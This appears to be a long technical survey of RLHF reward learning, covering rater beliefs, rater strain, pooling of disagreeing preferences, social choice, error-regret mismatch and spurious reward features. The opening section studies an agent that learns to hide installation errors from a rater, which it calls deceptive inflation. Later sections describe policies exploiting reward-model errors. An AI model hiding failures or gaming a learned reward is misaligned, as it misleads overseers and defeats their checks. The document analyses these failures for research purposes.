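| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

"Suspicious" refers to how likely the rater thinks a hidden failure is when the log doesn't mention CUDA. At 50%, the rater scores that log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. An open failure scores −4, so hiding errors scores higher and the agent learns to do it, which is called deceptive inflation. With these rewards and an even chance of success, this happens whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5 in 6.

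More suspicion leads to a different failure, called overjustification, when an installation is unlikely to succeed. The agent should then stop, but a rater who is 90% suspicious treats stopping as probable concealment. The agent learns to attempt the installation openly to avoid looking as if it is hiding something, and its average return is −2.5 instead of 1. Telling raters to be more suspicious is therefore not a general solution.

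### When knowing the rater's beliefs is enough

A developer who knew what raters believed could account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons would then determine, up to a constant, the return that raters expect given each thing they might see. Two sets of returns would remain indistinguishable if their difference averaged to the same constant under every belief that raters form.

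The CUDA example still has a dangerous ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater thinks both are equally likely. The true reward for success is 10 in either case, but rewards of −90 without suppression and 110 with it have the same average, so they lead to the same choices by the rater. An agent trained on those rewards would hide errors, even though the developer had modelled the rater's beliefs perfectly. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity changes which policies are best. In this example, the developer could remove it by including the agent's commands in the log.

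In another example, modelling beliefs restores identifiability. An agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a numerical library. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, so its log looks the same as the log from stopping after Python. All other outcomes leave distinct logs, so the comparisons determine their returns up to a shared constant.

Those outcomes also reveal the return for stopping after Python. Comparing an agent that does nothing with one that fails at once shows how much a failure costs. Adding that cost back to the return for "Python installed, NumPy failed" gives the return for "Python installed, then stopped". Suppose this is 1, the rater thinks a silent log means success 90% of the time, and the rater's choices imply an expected return of 5.5 for that log. The return x for a silent success then satisfies

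0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x = 5.5

so x is 6. The calculation depends on the assumption that returns are sums of rewards for individual states. If a failure could cost different amounts in different histories, the return for stopping would remain unknown.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF didn't find the best policy in any of the four settings. Modelling the rater's beliefs found it in three, but in one of these the theory predicted that the data would leave the reward ambiguous, and they attributed that success to luck. In the fourth, the agent still learned to hide errors. They fitted exact choice probabilities in tiny environments, so the tests show that the idea can work but not that it is practical.

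Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if knowing them exactly would leave no ambiguity about the returns, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. What counts as small depends on the case, because the bound on the resulting errors can be very large when two returns are nearly indistinguishable. When ambiguity remains, a developer who models the beliefs correctly but picks the wrong candidate for the returns can end up with a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would produce.

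A belief about every possible history would also be impossible to write down for a complex task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs by a few features the rater cares about, such as whether a robot grasped the ball and whether it knocked over a glass. The rater's score is the sum of the rewards for the features they believe are present.

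The developer can still infer the reward from a rater with wrong beliefs if the developer knows those beliefs and they vary enough. Suppose the rater believes the robot grasped the ball in one clip and gives it 10. In another clip, the rater believes the robot grasped the ball and knocked over a glass, and gives it 7. The developer can infer a reward of 10 for grasping and −3 for the glass, even if the robot never touched the ball in either clip. If the rater had seen only the second clip, the developer would know only that the two rewards add up to 7. In general, Lang and Forré prove that the returns are identifiable if combinations of the rater's believed features can reproduce the true features of every possible history.

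Lang and Forré also relax the requirement to know the rater's features exactly. A richer set of features is enough if the rater's features can be calculated from it as weighted sums, in a way that fits the rater's beliefs, and if the richer set also leaves no ambiguity. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models could supply these features, but they haven't tested this. The main theory also assumes that raters give numerical scores, which are more informative than choices.

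### Tired and distressed raters

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress, fatigue or repeated exposure to disturbing material can also change what raters prefer. The paper describes a way to look for this effect but reports no data.

Collecting more votes would not average out such a change, because raters would share it. Suppose 20% of votes come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the more comforting of two answers. The comforting answer then gains 3 points overall. If the split would otherwise have been even, the learned reward gap is 0.12 instead of 0. With a drift penalty of weight 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the ratio of the comforting answer's probability to the other's by 3.3.

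Shared working conditions can also make a dataset less precise than its size suggests. In a hypothetical dataset, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and each gives one vote. If votes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters are as informative as about 48 independent ones. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has measured how much this strain affects preference ratings.

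Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters favour immediate and unconditional emotional support. Only one of their five predictions is directly about the raters, namely that this preference should grow as they see more distressing content. Testing it requires private data from the companies that employ the raters. The other four are about the resulting models, which should, for example, validate distressed users' feelings more and redirect those users less. Companies might also train models to do this deliberately, so observing it would not show that rater strain was the cause.

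The proposed pilot study would compare three versions of an open language model, Tulu 3, on 200 prompts to test whether the measurements are reliable. It could not test whether strain affects raters, because another model, GPT-4o, provided preference ratings for the training data.

Checking a reward model against new votes from the same raters would not reveal the problem, because those votes would be skewed in the same way. Developers who employ raters could record when each rater voted and what they had seen beforehand, then show some pairs both early and late in a shift. A consistent change in the answers would be evidence that the rater's state matters. But raters who are under strain throughout may not change their answers, so developers would also need votes on the same pairs from people working under better conditions.

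## Pooling raters who disagree

Raters who are rested and can see everything may still want different things. Developers usually pool the votes and fit one reward to them, as if a single person had cast them all. The fitted reward may match neither any one rater's preferences nor the average of the raters' preferences.

### A majority of six in ten

Suppose ten raters compare two answers. Six value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other four value A at 0 and B at 10. If each rater votes for the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the votes, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts A's reward 0.41 above B's. But B has the higher average value, 4 against 0.6.

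In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from rich families and vote against answers about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly from this, but poorer students lose information they may need to afford college.

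The votes don't show which answer has the higher average value. If the four raters valued B at 1 instead of 10, they would vote the same way, but A would have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only votes of this kind can always rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited data.

Random errors help a little, because raters make more of them when they care less. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, the six choose A only 73% of the time, while the four almost always choose B. A's share of the votes falls to 44%, so B gets the higher reward. But the learned gap is only 0.25, while the averages differ by 3.4. And if the six had valued A at 3, A would have won 57% of the votes, even though B would still have had the higher average.

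### What the pooled reward measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's votes but is not an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, or the rater's passing errors. They prove that when all pairs are equally common, as in Xing's example, the learned rewards rank answers by their overall share of wins, called the Borda count, whatever the hidden context. This is because, at the best fit, the model's predicted share of wins for each answer equals the actual share, and an answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted share against every rival.

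The Borda count is an old voting rule, and it can disagree with both the average and the majority. In this example, 60% of raters have one set of values, 40% have another, and nobody makes mistakes:

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

A has the highest average and wins 60% of the votes against B and against C, but B gets the highest pooled reward because it wins every vote against C. Without C, A would come first.

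The larger group could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's Borda count would then drop to 40%, and C's would rise to only 50%.

Each rater's contribution to an answer's Borda count depends on how many other answers they rank below it, not on how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this leaves low-income students with too little influence, but also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which could be dangerous to satisfy.

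The pooled reward ranks answers by their average value if each rater's departures from the average are independent across answers, have the same distribution for every answer, and meet a mild technical requirement. Random errors may satisfy this condition, but real disagreement usually won't. The example with ten raters fails it because departures from the average are 0.4 or −0.6 for A, but −4 or 6 for B.

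The ranking also depends on which answers developers show raters. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater. One type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5. It also gets the highest learned reward when the third answer makes up 2% of the answers shown, but at 4% the first answer gets a higher one.

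### Raters with conflicting instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. Some raters had been told to prefer helpful and honest answers, and others to prefer harmless ones. The input to a reward model trained on all the comparisons doesn't include which instruction the rater was given. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher.

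| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness votes | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness votes | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on the pooled votes rated helpfulness nearly as well as the first model, but it still scored a quarter of the harmful answers above their alternatives.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that answer. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of the range, instead of the average, penalises those that some raters would strongly dislike. In one version, this cut how often the model preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. In another, the rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy dropped by two points. These figures are for the reward models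 only, as the researchers did not use them to train a chatbot.

The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers themselves rather than hidden context. The first version put the answers' share at 63% when trained on helpfulness votes, 53% on harmlessness votes and 41% on both. The second put it at 89%, 77% and 53%. The share was lowest for the pooled data in both versions, but 53% was the first version's result for harmlessness votes alone and the second's result for the pooled data. A developer can therefore interpret a figure only by comparing it with figures from the same version on other data.

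### Why one vote per person hides the mix

A developer who wants something other than the Borda count usually needs to know what mix of preferences the raters have. One forced choice from each anonymous rater cannot show this. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare several explanations for an even split:

| Explanation | Two different raters disagree | One rater asked twice disagrees | Raters who decline to choose, if allowed |
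|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A and half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Only the last two columns distinguish the explanations, and ordinary preference data contain neither. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the first two percentages measures lasting disagreement exactly. If votes for A count as 1 and votes for B as −1, the gap is half the variance between raters' average votes. In a large population of error-free raters split 60 to 40, two raters picked at random disagree 48% of the time and no rater disagrees with themselves. The result assumes that a rater's two answers are related only through the rater's preferences, so people who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are. The paper tests its methods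 only on synthetic data.

Asking twice shows that people differ, but much less about how strongly they feel. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that choices among three answers can fill this gap. Suppose half of all people like long answers and half like short ones. For the first half, the rewards for a short, medium and long answer are −w, 0 and w, and for the second half they are w, 0 and −w. Every pair then splits evenly, whatever the value of w. But when people pick the best of all three, the share who choose the medium answer depends on w:

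| Strength of preference, w | Share for any answer in a pair | Share for the medium answer among three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 24% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.7% |

If everyone had the same reward and raters split evenly on every pair of three answers, each answer should get a third of the choices when raters pick among all three. Xu and colleagues found that departures from this kind of rule mislead a developer who fits a single reward. A developer who fits a mixture of rewards can use these departures to work out the mixture.

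Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics. With unlimited people who each make one choice among at least three answers, the data identify how preferences are distributed in the population if:

- each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their choices follow the usual extension of Bradley–Terry;
- the features of the answers vary freely in every direction;
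- people's weights are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see;
- very large weights are rare enough.

The third condition fails if people write their own prompts and those with different tastes ask different questions. Even when all the conditions hold, the data show how common each set of preferences is, but not which people hold it.

In a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, training on three-way choices instead of pairs helped only modestly. Models trained on pairs predicted the opposed types' choices correctly 51.5% and 55.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three-way choices raised both figures to 58.4% but slightly lowered accuracy for the third type. Models trained with each person's type known reached about 76% and 77% for the opposed types.

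Many varied comparisons from one person can also identify that person's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so each rater would have to compare at least 4,096 pairs, and more to average out errors. Realistic methods therefore have to assume that people resemble one another in some way.

Averaging people's values requires a common scale, and even complete data on each person don't provide one, because votes don't show how consistent a rater is. In the first example, suppose Bradley–Terry noise applies and a developer infers from four raters' votes that they value B at 10. If those raters are ten times as consistent as the developer assumes, they actually value B at 1, and A has the higher average.

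### How far the average can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much pooling can reduce the average value users receive. They assume that each user's values lie between 0 and 1 and that all users follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same consistency, b. The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average value they could have had.

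With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b / 2) · (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

no matter how many users vote. For standard RLHF without a limit on drift, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number.

| Consistency, b | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit |
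|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.0 | 25 |

More consistent users make the problem worse, because it is harder to infer from their votes how strongly they feel. Suppose b is 5, a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, and the rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Votes on every pair of answers then split almost exactly in half. The special answer has an average value of 0.2 and each of the others 0.08, but it is almost impossible to tell from the votes which answer is special. With many answers to choose from, a method that has to guess will nearly always pick the wrong one.

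Asking each user for more comparisons doesn't remove the lower bound on distortion for standard RLHF, which ignores which votes came from the same person. Nash learning, which doesn't fit one reward function to all users, achieves the lowest possible distortion when each user gives one comparison, with or without a drift limit.

RLHF can do far worse when it must stay close to the starting model. Suppose b is 10. Of every 1,000 users, 999 value answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. C is the best answer, but the starting model almost never gives it, and having to stay close to that model keeps C rare, so the choice is effectively between A and B. If C makes up 99.9% of the answers that raters see, the learned rewards for A and B depend mostly on how often each beats C. B beats C about 10 times in 10,000, mostly because of the one user who prefers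 it, and A beats C about 6 times. RLHF therefore chooses B, although A's average value is about 100 times as high.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with b. Their example relies on a large mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model gives, and they leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. These are worst-case results, so a developer can't use them to estimate the loss on an ordinary dataset.

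### Cycles and the detail of the representation

Disagreement can also produce votes that no single reward fits. Suppose three equally large groups rank answers A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each group is consistent, but two thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, and adding the log-odds around the loop would detect it.

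As noted earlier, a reward model can miss such a cycle if its numerical representation treats different answers as identical. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong, Yu and Poupart, splits the model's avoidable loss into two parts:

avoidable loss = KL(actual votes ‖ votes as represented) + KL(votes as represented ‖ model's predictions)

The formula averages both terms over all pairs. "Votes as represented" means the vote shares after averaging over answers that the representation treats as identical. The first term, the embedding loss, comes from ignoring differences between answers. The second, the agreement cost, comes from preferences that the learned reward does not fit. A richer representation reduces the first term but can increase the second by revealing preference cycles.

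In the example with three groups, a representation that separates all three answers has no embedding loss. The best reward gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, so the agreement cost is 0.057 per comparison. If the representation treats A and C as identical, the votes split evenly for every represented pair, so the agreement cost is zero but the embedding loss is 0.057. The total is therefore 0.057 in both cases.

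Dong, Yu and Poupart measured embedding loss and agreement cost on synthetic data and on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the representation grew more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

That last finding is a weak reason to prefer a coarse representation. A richer representation that keeps every distinction of a coarser one can reproduce all of its rewards, so with unlimited data and an exact fit the total cannot rise. Any rise must come from something else, such as limited data, an incomplete fit or a restriction on the rewards. The finding is a better reason to look for cycles in the original votes, since a low agreement cost may only mean that the model cannot tell the disputed answers apart.

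### What Arrow's theorem implies

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible collection of individual rankings into one group ranking while meeting three conditions. The group must prefer A to B if everyone does, its ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two, and no single person may dictate the result.

A learned reward ranks the answers to a prompt, so any method that builds one from raters' individual rankings alone and works for every population must break one of these conditions. The Bradley–Terry fit breaks the second, because adding C to the comparisons moved B above A.

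The theorem does not imply that fitting a reward is impossible, or that people's votes always form cycles. It also does not rule out ranking answers by their average value, because an average uses the strength of preferences as well as their order. However, developers can do this only if they can measure strength on a scale that is comparable between people.

### Whose preferences should count

Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, argues that technical decisions, such as which raters to ask, are also decisions about whose preferences count. Developers who accept the standard fit have chosen the Borda count, even if they never meant to. In the example with ten raters, the main alternatives lead to very different policies:

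| Aim | Policy | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Maximise the average | Always B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Fit separate rewards | A for the six, B for the four | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Maximise the lowest value | A 91% of the time | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Minimise the largest regret | B 91% of the time | 0.09 | 9.1 | 3.7 |

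The case for the average rests partly on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses to justify weighted sums. If the group's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Equal weights then give the average. But the average requires data on how strong each rater's preferences are, and raters who know this have a reason to exaggerate.

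Following the majority avoids having to compare how strongly different people feel, and it prevents a few people with extreme preferences from overruling everyone else. It suits questions where the stakes are similar for everyone. It works badly when a majority gains a little and a minority loses a lot, and it gives no answer when the votes form a cycle. With more than two answers, a developer who wants the majority's choice has to compute it from the vote on each pair, because the pooled reward may rank a different answer first.

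Protecting the worst-off group makes sense when a serious loss to a few people matters more than small gains to many. But the developer has to define "worst-off", since the rules in the last two rows of the table protect different groups. Maximising the lowest value favours A because the six have little to gain from any policy. Minimising the largest regret, where regret is how far a group falls short of its own best policy, favours B because the four have more to lose.

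Preference data also can't establish which group is worst off, because each group's rewards have a free constant. Adding 5 to one group's rewards can change which group looks worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, among rules that combine the groups' rewards one answer at a time, only weighted sums are sure to rank answers the same way whatever the constants are. Regret avoids the problem because it is the difference between two values from the same group, so the constant cancels. In simulations based on opinion polls from four countries, a method Chidambaram and colleagues designed to reduce the largest regret lowered it from 3.18 to 1.73.

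One compromise is to maximise the average while limiting how much any person or group may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this when each person's values are a weighted sum of known features. They measure gains and losses relative to choosing at random, which also removes the free constant.

Fitting separate rewards gives the highest average in the table because nobody has to compromise, but it requires the developer to know which group each user belongs to. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give a method that works even when groups overlap, and prove that it achieves the best possible distortion bound within every group at once. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning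 with one policy for everyone. Both figures are much lower than the theoretical worst cases, but choosing a coffee is much simpler than judging a chatbot's answers.

Separate rewards are a poor fit for questions of fact or safety, where a shared standard may matter more than individual taste, as Shirali and colleagues note. For example, a developer can let users choose the length and tone of answers while applying the same rules about dangerous advice to everyone.

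## Testing whether a learned reward is good enough to optimise

Developers usually check a learned reward's accuracy on preference comparisons held out of its training data. Those comparisons involve answers from the starting policy or similar models. Training the policy on this reward changes which answers it gives, and the reward may be badly wrong about the new ones.

Suppose ordinary answers to a prompt are worth about 0 and a terrible one is worth −5. The learned reward is right about the ordinary answers but overrates the terrible one by 10, giving it a score of 5, so a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the terrible answer every time. Tests on the starting policy's answers can miss this. If that policy gives the terrible answer once in 1,000 times, the average error over its answers is only 10 / 1,000 = 0.01. Only one pair of answers in 500 includes the terrible one, so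 the reward model can rank 99.8% of pairs correctly, and a test set of 1,000 pairs has a 14% chance of not including the terrible answer at all.

### Error-regret mismatch

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) calls this failure an error-regret mismatch. The learned reward has a low average error on the training distribution, but a policy optimal for it has high regret. Regret here applies to a whole policy and runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

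Whether a data distribution is safe depends on two chosen limits, one on the learned reward's error and one on the policy's regret. The distribution is safe if every learned reward within the error limit leads only to policies within the regret limit. A single reward function that is within the error limit but leads to a policy that exceeds the regret limit makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that function.

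Low error does guarantee low regret if the data give every possible step some probability and the error is small enough. In the example, the terrible answer is 5 worse than the others, and an error on it counts for only 1/1,000 of the average, so an average error below 0.005 prevents the learned reward from ranking that answer highest. If the starting policy gave that answer once in a million times, the error would have to be below 0.000005. Fluri and colleagues' general bound also depends on the probability of the rarest step, and they show that nobody could loosen it much. In a realistic environment, the bound requires an error too small to achieve.

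If the developer fixes the error limit in advance, a distribution is unsafe whenever it rarely covers the steps that some bad policy takes. In some tasks, every distribution is unsafe. Suppose a chatbot could give a harmful answer in 1,000 styles, such as one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. However the developer divides the training data, at least one style makes up no more than 1 in 1,000 answers. Overrating that style by 6 then adds at most 0.006 to the average error but is enough to make the harmful answer optimal.

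### What a drift penalty repairs

With a drift penalty, the best policy no longer always gives the terrible answer. The formula for that policy multiplies the answer's odds by exp(5/β), where β is the penalty weight. Training to the optimum raises the answer's probability from 0.1% to 1.2% if β is 2, to 13% if β is 1, and to 96% if β is 0.5.

The penalty offers less protection against rarer answers than it seems to. The learned lead that an answer needs to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so the average error can shrink towards zero while the damage stays the same. With β at 1 and a true reward of −5, the figures are:

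| Starting probability of the terrible answer | Learned lead that gives it a 50% chance after training | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 0.000019 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 20.7 | 0.000000026 |

Fluri and colleagues prove that in RLHF, the trained policy can have high regret even if the learned reward predicts raters' choices almost perfectly on the starting model's answers. This can happen if, for every prompt, the starting model gives some bad answer a low enough probability. They expect language models to meet this condition, because so many answers are possible that nearly all of them are very unlikely.

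The penalty does guarantee that the trained policy has lower regret than the starting policy if the data cover everything and the error is small enough. The exception is when the starting policy was already the best one after allowing for the penalty. But the error may again have to be impractically small.

These are worst-case results, and Fluri and colleagues call them only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. Training may rarely produce the reward functions that lead to these worst cases, and it may stop before the policy learns to exploit the errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that if the learned and true rewards differ only on answers that are improbable enough at the start, training on either one for a limited time produces nearly the same policy. This happens because policy gradient training changes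 the policy's scores for improbable answers very slowly.

A simple policy with two answers shows how long this protection can last. The terrible answer has a reward of 5 and the other has a reward of 0. If each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, the terrible answer takes about 50 units of time to go from 0.1% to 0.2%, but only about 51 more to reach 50%. A developer who stopped at 50 units would see almost nothing wrong. Shang and colleagues' guarantee weakens in a similar way, because the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time. It also assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a simplified policy.

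### Reusing a reward where actions have different results

A developer may learn a reward in one environment and use it in another, for example by moving a robot from a simulation to the real world. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.2) that this can fail even with unlimited data. The theorem applies to data, such as demonstrations, that don't determine how reward is distributed among an action's possible outcomes. For any choice of average rewards for the actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and gives exactly those averages in the new environment.

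Suppose a simulated robot drops a glass 20% of the time after grabbing it, while the real robot drops it 50% of the time.

| Reward function | Holding the glass | Dropping it | Average in simulation | Average for the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | −4 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Learned, first candidate | −2 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Learned, second candidate | −20 | 80 | 0 | 30 |

Demonstrations in the simulation can't distinguish these three. The two averages give two equations for two unknown rewards, and the equations have a solution whenever the two sets of probabilities differ. The smaller the difference, the more extreme the rewards must be. If the real robot dropped the glass 21% of the time, an average of 3 would require rewards of −60 and 240. A developer who can rule out such large rewards therefore has some protection when the environments are nearly alike.

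The theorem applies only to rewards that depend on the successor state, which here is whether the robot ends up holding the glass. If the true reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible and the problem doesn't arise. But restricting the learned reward in the same way doesn't help if people care about the outcome. Grabbing would then get a reward of 0, its average in the simulation, even on the real robot, where the true average is −1.5.

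Preference data can avoid the problem if raters judge by partial return, because noisy comparisons of segments of any length then determine the reward of every possible transition. Only outcomes that never occur in training remain unknown. Raters who judge by regret don't provide this information, because regret doesn't depend on which outcome chance produces. Anyone who plans to reuse a reward elsewhere therefore has another reason to ask raters about outcomes as well as decisions.

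### Rewards that fit preferences for the wrong reasons

Even in a single environment, a learned reward can predict preferences through features that don't cause them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies this in simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a person's arm. The experimenters generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could check the results against it.

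| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the bad policy scored higher than the good one under the learned reward. The training algorithm therefore did not fail, since it found behaviour with a very high learned reward.

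The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the data, fast joints correlated slightly with high reward, and spinning pushed joint speeds far beyond any in the comparisons. In Feeding, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the reward model learned to favour moving it further in the same direction. The robot then carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

Each reward model was trained on 52,326 comparisons, but these were all the possible pairs of just 324 trajectories. The test comparisons came from 60 other trajectories. The experimenters generated both sets of trajectories by adding random actions to a good policy, and neither set contained a spinning arm. More comparisons of this kind helped in some tasks. Success in Feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but success in Itch Scratching stayed close to zero.

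Tien and colleagues use the term "distractors" for inputs that play no part in the true reward. In Reacher, these included the joint angles and speeds. Removing all of them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the number of distractors grew. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which was part of the task.

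Hiding a relevant feature, the food, from the Feeding reward model also cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot spilled the food before bringing the spoon to the mouth. Noisy preferences made the policies much worse too, although held-out accuracy stayed high. One reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

The failure is not universal. In a running task, where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, reward models trained on 7,140 or more comparisons roughly agreed with the true reward. All the raters were simulated, and the reward models were small networks trained from scratch. The success rates don't carry over to reward models built on language models, which start with far more knowledge. But the experiments show that a reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail almost completely.

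### Separating causes from correlates

Causal methods are designed to make the reward depend only on features that influence people's preferences. If good answers in a dataset are always long and bad ones always short, a reward for length fits the data as well as a reward for quality. A second dataset in which good answers are short would distinguish the two rewards.

Some methods require the developer to name the misleading feature. Wang and colleagues (2025) added a penalty to reward-model training that discourages the reward from varying with a chosen feature, such as length. Other methods are designed to find such features automatically. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide a reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only the first part feeds into the reward, and a penalty limits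 how much information it can hold. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the model is trained to prevent this. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.

Yang and colleagues tested this by adding the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both, so it no longer indicated which answer was preferred. Adding the prefix reduced an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 70.6% to 59.2%, and the factored model's from 72.3% to 70.6%.

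Another test changed only the final answer to a mathematics problem. A good reward model should give a lower score when a correct answer is made wrong. The accuracy figures below are averages over two mathematics benchmarks, but the edits were applied to those two and five other benchmarks.

| Reward model | Held-out accuracy | Score falls when a correct answer becomes wrong | Trained policy's accuracy |
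|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 29.1% | 48.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 65.0% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| Factored | 70.1% | 86.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM and GoalRM are earlier attempts to improve reward models' representations. InfoRM's held-out accuracy was less than two points below the standard model's, but the edits exposed a serious weakness, and the policy trained on InfoRM scored far below the starting model's 66.9%. Part of that drop came from answers that lacked the required format. Four reward models are too few to show how well such edits predict results in general, but the results in the table are a good reason to try them.

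The paper also includes an identifiability theorem. It assumes that an answer's representation is an invertible mixture of relevant and spurious factors, and that the reward depends only on the relevant ones. It also needs data from several environments, which could be different groups of users or sources of answers, and makes these assumptions about them:

- Environments differ only in the spurious factors, and the relation between the relevant factors and the reward is always the same.
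- The spurious factors vary enough that any pattern involving them is more common in some environments than in others.
- The learned representation has the same distribution in every environment.
- The relevant factors contain exactly the information needed to predict the reward, and the learned representation contains at least that much.

The learned representation then determines the relevant factors up to an invertible transformation, so it identifies which information matters but not how much each factor should contribute to the reward.

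The theorem supports the method less than it appears to, because the training objective does not use environment labels and so does not directly enforce the third condition. The second predictor may even be counterproductive. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the model has to remove length from the part meant for spurious features, leaving only the information limit to keep length out of the reward.

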